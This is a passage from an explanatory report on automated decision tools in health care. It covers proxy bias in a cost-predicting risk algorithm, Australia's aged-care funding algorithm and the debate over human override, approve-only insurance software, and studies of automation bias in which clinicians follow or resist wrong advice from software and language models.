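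The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. So when a Black patient and a white patient had the same score, the Black patient was usually sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

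The developers wanted to find people who needed care, but they trained the model to predict what care had cost. Cost data is easier to obtain, but it depends on who could get treatment in the first place. The same problem with the training target arises in triage tools.

The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In the manufacturer's data, it reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. That figure was calculated from existing records, so it doesn't show how many more patients received help.

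In 2024 the US federal health department issued a rule requiring organisations it funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. Some companies now test their products for unequal error rates, as Anterior did with the system described below. Such a test might not have exposed the 2019 problem, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of illness.

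### Training on past refusals

An insurer could train a model on its past decisions to approve or refuse requests, instead of writing out its criteria. The model would learn to copy the reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. MACPAC cites a 2022 report in which a federal inspector general found that Medicare Advantage plans had incorrectly denied requests.

Appeals correct few of these records. At the rates that Carroll cited, 1,000 refusals would lead to 117 appeals, of which 96 would succeed. Even if the developers used the final outcome of every case, 904 requests would stay in the training data as refusals, including 883 that nobody had looked at again. If they used only the first decision, the model would also learn to treat as refusals the 96 requests for which the insurer had reversed its decision.

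The errors may affect some patients more than others. When doctors have no time to appeal, more mistaken refusals go uncorrected, so a model could learn that requests from an understaffed clinic tend to fail. Once the model is in use, its recommendations influence later decisions, and an insurer that retrains it on those decisions will partly be training it to reproduce its own earlier recommendations.

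Written criteria avoid this problem because they state what the patient has to show. They can still be too strict, but a doctor or regulator can read them and object.

### Calculating a level of support from an assessment form

Australia's Support at Home programme subsidises services such as cleaning and food preparation for older people who live at home. It has eight ongoing levels of funding, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* (2026). An error of one level therefore changes a person's budget by about A$9,600 a year on average.

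An assessor interviews the person and enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains that the tool converts the answers into scores, then applies rules to put the person in one of the eight levels. The national audit office (ANAO) calls the algorithm rules-based in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The health department replied that it is not aware of any AI in the assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

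The fullest official account of the tool's algorithm is in *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal emails and briefings that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm first assesses what the person can do, then how well their present arrangements meet their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one case more complicated than another with similar abilities and needs. The published rules set out the first two steps but omit the third step's regression equations, formulas that give each factor a numerical weight.

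The documents also confirm that an assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the level the tool produces. Assessors may override the tool only to recommend certain other services, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still includes steps for overriding to the restorative and end-of-life pathways. The software therefore has an override function, but the department tells assessors not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4, and monitors how they use it.

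The department's reason is partly legal, since the rules prescribe the criteria for each level and, on its reading, allow no other result. It also argues that the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding. This is a serious argument when a programme's budget is limited. If assessors could change levels freely, a person's funding might depend on which assessor visited or how well a relative argued.

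But a rule can treat people consistently only on the facts it takes into account. People with motor neurone disease can lose abilities within weeks, and Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. People with other fast-moving or unusual conditions may face the same problem without a separate pathway.

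The data behind the algorithm came from a 2023 trial in which the department tested the assessment form on 22,002 people. The trial was not meant to show that the algorithm could work without human judgement. The department hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to assess whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding decisions. Taylor Fry recommended a period in which the system would not directly affect funding, and did not examine whether the system would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also noted that assessors had used the cognition tests very little in the first half of the trial. The department later cited the 22,000 assessments in an answer it prepared for assessors who asked how they could know the outcome was right.

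Early guidance promised assessors an override, Liao reports, but the department withdrew it before the tool went live in November 2025. Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

By early June 2026, people had requested 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of these requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and the department found no legal basis for 102. Liao's figures don't account for the other 65. Of the 224 decisions with a clear ruling, the department changed or set aside 59%. As with American appeals, that share can't be applied to uncontested cases, and some of the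 changes may have corrected an assessor's entry rather than the algorithm.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended changing the law so officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. The department said it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the 2023 trial used an earlier version of the tool and took place under earlier legislation.

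The Ombudsman described many of the results as inappropriate, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, but he did not test whether they were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The department published more information about the algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also called for clinicians to have the power to override the algorithm.

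The government has so far added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao reports that assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who disagrees with the result can therefore change the funding level only by changing the answers. Some answers will need correcting, but an assessor who has recorded everything accurately cannot honestly change any. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool is due in the first half of that year.

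Automation bias can't explain why an Australian assessor accepts a wrong level, because the rules require the assessor to accept it. The bias could still affect how the assessor fills in the form or how an official later handles a request for review.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

American insurers commonly limit the software in the opposite direction. The approve-or-refer systems described earlier can approve a request or refer it to a person, but they cannot refuse it. This design risks some wrong approvals in order to avoid refusals that no person has considered.

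MACPAC recommended in June 2026 that federal guidance make this limit explicit for decisions on medical necessity in Medicaid. Its proposal also covers partial approvals. If a hospital requests two weeks of rehabilitation and the software approves only one, a person with the right expertise would have to authorise the refusal of the second week.

The main argument for one-sided automation is speed. A trained reviewer can take tens of minutes on the clinical part of a request, and a new federal rule cuts the time Medicaid managed care plans have for a decision from 14 days to 7. MACPAC cites vendors' reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. That figure covers only approvals, so it doesn't show how long other patients wait. Software also applies the same reading of a policy every time, which a tired reviewer may not do.

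Anterior's system works this way. Selvaraj and colleagues tested whether it made more errors for some groups of patients than for others by comparing its recommendations on 7,166 real requests, under 27 medical policies, with the decisions of experienced registered nurses. Like the software, the nurses could either approve a request or escalate it.

| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
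| Software approved | 2,901 | 230 | 3,131 |
| Software escalated | 203 | 3,832 | 4,035 |
| Total | 3,104 | 4,062 | 7,166 |

The software disagreed with the nurses in 433 cases, or 6%. The researchers compared this error rate between groups rather than approval rates, because medical criteria legitimately differ by age and sex and a gap in approvals could reflect different illnesses. A gap in errors suggests that the software works less well for one group.

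The researchers decided in advance that a gap of up to five percentage points would not matter in practice. They would conclude that two groups were treated alike only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, fell within that limit. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. It was also 5.8% for patients aged 22 to 50 and 6.3% for those over 50. Patients with Medicaid or marketplace insurance, whom the researchers treated as poorer, had a rate of 5.9%, against 5.7% for those with commercial or employer plans. All these comparisons stayed within the limit, including after adjustment for differences between the medical policies.

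The result for race was inconclusive. The records stated a patient's race in only about 13% of cases, and 164 patients were identifiably non-white. Their error rate was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for white patients. But after one of the adjustments, the data were compatible with anything from a gap of 4.7 points in one direction to a gap of 5.5 in the other. With this sample, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting a five-point gap.

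A limit of five percentage points is also generous when the overall error rate is 6%. Two groups could have error rates of 6% and almost 11%, and the difference would still count as negligible. The measured gaps for sex, age and insurance were much smaller, so the choice of limit matters mainly for anyone who adopts the method elsewhere.

A greater weakness is that the error rate combines two mistakes with opposite effects on the patient. A false approval gives a patient treatment that a nurse would have questioned, while an unnecessary escalation delays treatment for a patient who qualifies. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 patients have 60 errors each. The first group has 50 unnecessary escalations and 10 false approvals, and the second has 10 unnecessary escalations and 50 false approvals. Both groups have the same error rate, but the first has five times as many needless delays.

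The study also depends on the nurses' decisions being right. They reviewed the cases after the software had made its recommendations, and the paper does not say whether they could see those recommendations. If they could, automation bias may account for some of the agreement between the nurses and the software. Anterior was testing its own product. The study ends when a nurse escalates a case, so it can't show which groups an insurer eventually refused.

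Automating only approvals can lead reviewers to strongly expect that a request will fail. Without the software, the nurses would see all 7,166 requests and approve 43% of them. If the software's approvals took effect automatically, the nurses would see only the 4,035 requests it escalated and would approve 203 of them, or 5%.

A nurse's escalation is a request for further review, and a doctor may approve many of the escalated cases, so that 5% is not an estimate of how many escalated patients deserve treatment. But a doctor who knows that both the software and a nurse declined to approve a request may start from the same expectation.

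Nobody would routinely check the 3,131 automatic approvals, including the 230 that the nurses would have escalated. Those errors cost the insurer money and may expose some patients to treatment they don't need. If the insurer later trained a new model on its decisions, the training data would include those errors as correct approvals.

Poor paperwork alone can get an eligible patient's request escalated. The hip-fracture patient meets every criterion, but the software could not read one scanned letter, so her request waits for a person to review it while better-documented requests go through in seconds. Her rehabilitation then depends on a clinician opening the scan.

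## Why people defer to automated advice, and how to measure it

Whether that clinician opens the scan depends partly on how people behave around software that is usually right. Psychologists first studied this behaviour in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and watching for faults.

### From cockpits to clinics

In the 1990s the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut in which pilots relied on a computer's prompts instead of looking at their instruments. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported on simulated flights in which pilots of computerised aircraft could make omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" confirming signs that they had expected but that were not there. A reviewer who says she checked the notes may therefore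 be sincere but mistaken.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

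| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 at which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 at which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 at which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is calculated from the other figures in its column.) Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. Their average was therefore five points higher, even though they missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. In a second experiment, Skitka found that adding another crew member to share the watch reduced neither kind of error.

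Researchers at the time treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the two, arguing that both result from how people divide their attention. Someone juggling several tasks pays less attention to those the automation seems to be handling, and so misses problems it doesn't flag. The same person may follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the evidence against it, or looked without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices.

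Goddard and colleagues then reviewed 74 studies from several fields and considered how trust, confidence and experience influence automation bias. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the evidence on experience conflicts. Clinicians who grow more confident in their own decisions rely on technology less, but those who grow used to a device may start to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. A nurse who has done triage for twenty years and used the same tool for two has both kinds of experience.

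### Workload and learned trust

The simplest explanation for deference is that checking takes time. Suppose a nurse needs one minute to check a suggested urgency level and always spots an error when she does. She spends 20 minutes for every error she finds if the tool is wrong in 1 case out of 20, and 100 minutes if it is wrong in 1 out of 100. In a full department, that leaves less time to care for other patients. So as the tool becomes more accurate, she has less reason to check any single case.

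If time is the cause, people should defer more when they are busier. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under multiple-task load, when manual work competed with the automated task for attention. But Lyell and colleagues varied both interruptions and case complexity in their prescribing experiment, and neither changed the number of automation-bias errors. The two findings may be compatible, because an interruption suspends a task, while a joystick and gauges need attention at the same time. Skitka's results are harder to reconcile with time as the cause. If her students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the students without it, but they didn't, and they reported working just as hard.

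Another explanation is that people stop checking a system because it is usually right. This predicts that people who think more highly of a system will check it less, and that they will look less at the original evidence over time. Skitka found some support for the first prediction, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But students followed the aid's wrong instructions in 3.9 of the 6 cases even though, on average, they underestimated its accuracy, believing it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

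In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists who compared a photo of the pills in a bottle with a reference photo of the right medicine, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. When the advice was on the screen, the pharmacists gave it 19% to 26% of their glances, but they looked at the photo of the bottle as often as they did without it. When the advice was wrong, they spent longer looking at both photos.

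This counts against the idea that people simply stop looking, but the test was weak. The software is normally right in more than 98% of cases, but the researchers included extra mistakes so that it was right in only 79%, which gave the pharmacists little chance to become complacent. The pharmacists also knew that a webcam was tracking their eyes. And looking longer at a photo does not guarantee that a person will notice what is wrong with it, as the false memories of Mosier's pilots suggest.

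### Anchoring, confident wording and blame

Reviewers who see advice before forming their own view may anchor on it, starting from the advice and adjusting too little. A nurse who first sees "level 3" would then ask whether anything rules out level 3, and might settle on it for a patient she would have put in level 2 unprompted. If anchoring is the cause, the same wrong advice should do less damage when reviewers see it after committing to an answer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats anchoring on a system's output as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

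Anchoring on first-seen advice can't explain every case of deference, because people also give up answers they have already written down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician abandoned the right answer.

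Fluent writing may make people more likely to defer to advice from language models. A model can phrase a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, whereas a colleague who is unsure usually sounds unsure. If so, reviewers should accept the same advice more often when it is worded confidently, whether or not it is correct. Sánchez considers this plausible but finds no direct test of it.

The nearest evidence comes from Chanda and colleagues, who asked physicians whether each source a model cited supported its answer. Physicians who had been right before seeing a wrong answer from the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so these figures show an association. Physicians already persuaded by the model's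 answer might have judged its sources more favorably.

Reviewers may also defer because departing from advice carries more personal blame than following it. If the nurse raises the man to level 2 and he turns out to have a cold, the record shows an override with her name on it, whereas if she confirms level 3 and he deteriorates, it shows that she and the software agreed. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that reviewers will follow advice they privately believe to be wrong, and will do so more often where managers monitor overrides. Better displays and more time would not help such a reviewer, because she has already checked the advice.

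We can still only guess how much fear of blame drives reviewers' decisions. In a related test, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Students in Skitka's study made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. That finding suggests that reviewers may make errors because the software makes them feel less responsible, which is nearly the opposite of fearing blame for contradicting it.

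### Adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice

These explanations all concern cases in which the reviewer and the system disagree, and only those cases show how much a reviewer relies on the system. Chanda and colleagues use two measures, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues. Adoption of correct advice, or relative AI reliance (RAIR), is the share of cases in which the reviewer switched to the right answer, out of those where the reviewer was initially wrong and the system was right. Resistance to wrong advice, or relative self-reliance (RSR), is the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer, out of those where the reviewer was initially right and the system was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

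In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer alone is right in 800 and the system alone in 900.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Reviewer wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Assume that the reviewer stays right in the 760 cases where both are right and stays wrong in the 60 where both are wrong. The number of right final decisions is then

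760 + 140 × adoption + 40 × resistance

| Adoption | Resistance | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 760 + 91 + 26 = 877 |
| 65% | 20% | 760 + 91 + 8 = 859 |
| 100% | 0% (total deference) | 760 + 140 + 0 = 900 |
| 100% | 100% | 760 + 140 + 40 = 940 |

Either measure is misleading on its own. A reviewer can get a perfect adoption rate by accepting all advice, or a perfect resistance rate by rejecting all of it. Someone who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would score 50% on both, and a weighted coin would raise one rate by as much as it lowered the other. The two rates therefore add up to more than 100% only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the second row of the table they add up to 85%, because this reviewer accepts wrong advice more often (80% of the time) than correct advice (65%).

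Counting how often reviewers accept the system's advice can't replace measuring adoption and resistance separately. A reviewer with 65% adoption and 65% resistance switches to the system's answer in 105 of the 180 disagreements, 91 times rightly and 14 times wrongly. A reviewer with 55% adoption and 30% resistance also switches 105 times, but ends up right in only 849 cases.

The physicians in the dermatology study had results close to the first row of the example. Their adoption was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and their resistance 64.6% (31 of 48). Their accuracy over 736 answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six cases, the model's advice had matched their right answer. Neither rate includes such cases, which is a small gap in the method.

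Both rates are hard to measure in ordinary work, because someone has to record the reviewer's answer before the advice appears, and few services have a reason to do that. Estimates of resistance also rely on few cases, because an accurate system is rarely wrong when the reviewer is right. With 48 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' resistance ran from 51% to 78%. Researchers can include more wrong advice in an experiment, as Tsai and colleagues did, but reviewers who see many errors may trust the system less than they would at work.

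### How deference can raise accuracy and do harm

Total deference in the example gives 900 correct decisions, more than the reviewer achieves alone or with either set of 65% rates. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy, which counts all errors as equal, would therefore tell its nurses to accept every suggestion.

Suppose the 140 cases that the system gets right and the nurse gets wrong are all patients she would have escalated needlessly, and the 40 that she gets right and the system gets wrong are all urgent patients it would leave in the waiting room. The valuation used earlier to set a threshold counts one missed patient as equal to 19 needless escalations. Deferring to the system therefore prevents 140 needless escalations but adds harm equivalent to 40 × 19 = 760, so patients are worse off overall even though accuracy rises by ten percentage points.

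Deference can also increase errors for one group of patients even when overall accuracy improves. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients speak little English, and the nurse alone is right for 80% of patients in each group. The system makes more errors on translated notes, so it is right for only 55 of the 100 but for 845 of the other 900. If the nurse always defers, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, with accuracy rising to 94% for the larger group and falling to 55% for the smaller one.

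The system could instead catch the dangerous cases and make its mistakes on trivial ones. Deferring to it would then be safer than its average accuracy implied. To find out which pattern applies, a service must check adoption and resistance separately for its most serious cases and for each large group of patients.

### Ignoring good advice

With both rates at 65%, the reviewer in the example gives up 14 right answers because of wrong advice, but also keeps 49 wrong answers that the system would have corrected. Under-reliance is the more common error because the system is right in most disagreements. The physicians in the dermatology study showed the same imbalance, keeping 61 wrong answers despite correct advice and giving up 17 right ones because of wrong advice.

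One reason may be that people expect machines to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which a single visible mistake damages trust disproportionately. People then underestimate the system, as Skitka's students did when they estimated that a 94% reliable aid was 82% reliable. Tsai and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst in which people who had seen an algorithm make an error lost confidence in it, even though it clearly outperformed human forecasters. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It may coexist with automation bias in the same department, or even in the same nurse, who might distrust the tool after one memorable mistake but accept its advice without thinking at the end of a long shift.

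Radiologists can misjudge how to combine an AI prediction with their own reading. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent opinions although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is weak evidence, and a radiologist who takes it as confirmation becomes too sure.

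Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help.

### People and software together

Reviews of AI-assisted decisions in medicine find mixed results, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reasons are often unclear. Part of the confusion comes from having two standards of success. A trial can test whether clinicians do better with the software than without it, or whether clinicians and software together do better than either does alone.

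Clinicians often meet the first standard when the task is to spot something in an image. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The reading workload fell by 44%. In a trial of colonoscopy, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. Neither trial tested the software alone, so they provide no evidence on the second question.

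The second standard is harder to meet. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems tested are now old, but more accurate AI would outperform people more often.

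Newer results fit that pattern. The dermatology model was right in 87.5% of the physicians' cases. The physicians gained almost 12 percentage points from its help but still did worse than the model. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written cases. Physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial can't show that the physicians ignored good advice, because they may not have gotten the model's best answer.

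The second standard is demanding. In the invented example, a reviewer whose adoption and resistance rates are equal needs both to exceed 78% to beat the system's 900. A reviewer who never gives up a right answer must still adopt correct advice in more than 71% of cases.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. A single cut-off is unlikely to apply everywhere, because it must depend on how accurate people are without the aid, and triage nurses' accuracy in the studies cited above was well below 70%.

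Most of these experiments also give the person and the software the same material. The dermatologists read the same written questions as the model, which left them few ways to be right when it was wrong. A triage nurse can use information the tool may never receive, such as a patient's colour or the smell of alcohol. Her 40 cases come largely from what she notices herself, so a test on written records would underestimate what a hospital loses when she defers.

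## What happens when clinicians are given wrong advice

To measure the effect of wrong advice, researchers need cases with a known right answer and a system that gets some of them wrong. Most create the errors themselves. They then compare the clinicians' answers with a baseline, such as the answers of colleagues who saw correct advice, or the same clinicians' answers before they saw any advice.

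### Deliberate errors in a chatbot's advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

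According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, then chose a leading diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the whole answer without knowing which advice the doctor had seen.

Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

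These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 points on average, before adjustment (twice 11.6). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice. Correct recommendations may have raised the first group's score above what doctors achieve alone. If unaided doctors would have scored 78%, for example, wrong advice would account for about 5 points of the unadjusted 11.6-point gap, and the loss of good advice for the other 7. All the doctors had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the course did not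 prevent the effect, but not whether the course reduced it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Doctors may follow wrong advice from people as readily as wrong advice from software. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice when unsure. However, one program can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

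### Convincing evidence for a wrong answer

The wrong answers in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study were the model's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which is openly available. For each multiple-choice question, a search program looked for relevant passages in clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. The model then answered from those passages and listed the ones it had used. Developers of clinical tools often use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, because a doctor can check an answer against its sources.

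The researchers asked the physicians to rate whether each cited passage supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not influence the rating.

With the model's help, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate and only one became less accurate. But the physicians' response to wrong advice depended heavily on how they rated the citations.

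| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted the model's answer when it was right | Gave up a right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians changed their minds almost as often for wrong advice as for correct advice when a citation seemed to support the answer. Without such a citation, they were much better at telling the two apart, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice.

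The physicians had good reason to trust an answer with a supporting citation. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions for which a majority found at least one supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. The danger comes from cited passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be worse than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

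Clinicians resisted wrong advice 34.8% of the time when it came with a seemingly supportive citation (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%) and 92% of the time when it did not (79% to 100%). The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the counts are small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, and, as explained earlier, it is only an association.

A second look at the questions may explain part of the gain in accuracy, because no physicians reconsidered their answers without help. None saw the model's answers without citations either, so the effect of the citations is also uncertain. The researchers drew the questions from the 45% of their collection for which the search program classified the material it found as sufficient, but a tool in a clinic would also have to handle questions like those in the other 55%.

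Software that reads images often displays a heatmap of the areas that most influenced its answer, which might help users spot a mistake. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested this with 94 radiographers and radiography students, who looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants saw the AI's heatmap first, then its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The model had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

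The feedback, a heatmap and a confidence figure, improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an abnormality. These were the cases where a reader most needed a warning. Each participant saw only three examinations, which limits what can be learned from the study about any one kind of error.

### Accepting half of the wrong advice, or almost none

For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians, a group more like the staff who do triage. Each participant read 21 short cases about common adult complaints, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right, and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated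 how much they trusted it. They then learned whether it had been right, and won or lost ten points.

Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of the 680 correct ones (84%). They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who accepted every recommendation and 52% for someone who rejected every one. One of the two sets of cases had a time limit of 45 seconds, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations.

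On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale. This doesn't show that people accepted advice they distrusted, because a similar gap could appear even if everyone acted in line with their trust. If everyone who accepted a recommendation rated their trust at 5 and everyone who rejected one rated it at 3, then at the study's acceptance rates, average trust would be about 4.7 for correct advice and 4.0 for wrong advice, which is close to the gap the researchers found. Choudhury and colleagues caution that their results do not show that individuals recognised an error before accepting it.

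The researchers also did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the recommendation. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have had no better answer in mind, especially since most nurses do not diagnose patients without a doctor. The participants came from a paid survey panel and nobody verified their credentials, so the 50% figure is best treated as preliminary.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers showed 24 sets of skin images to 223 dermatologists, recruited mainly through a German professional association. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made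 it wrong on 5 of the 24 sets.

The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers. They adopted correct advice in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384) and resisted wrong advice in 85.6% (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

The dermatologists gave up right answers after wrong advice (14% of the time) slightly more often than they corrected wrong answers after good advice (10%), so their high resistance to wrong advice does not show that they could recognise it. The scoring may have contributed to this difference, because a rating between 41 and 60 on the 100-point scale counted as wrong whatever the lesion was. Someone on the correct side could lose the point by moving into this middle band, while someone on the wrong side had to cross the whole band to gain it. The dermatologists' ratings did move slightly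 further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

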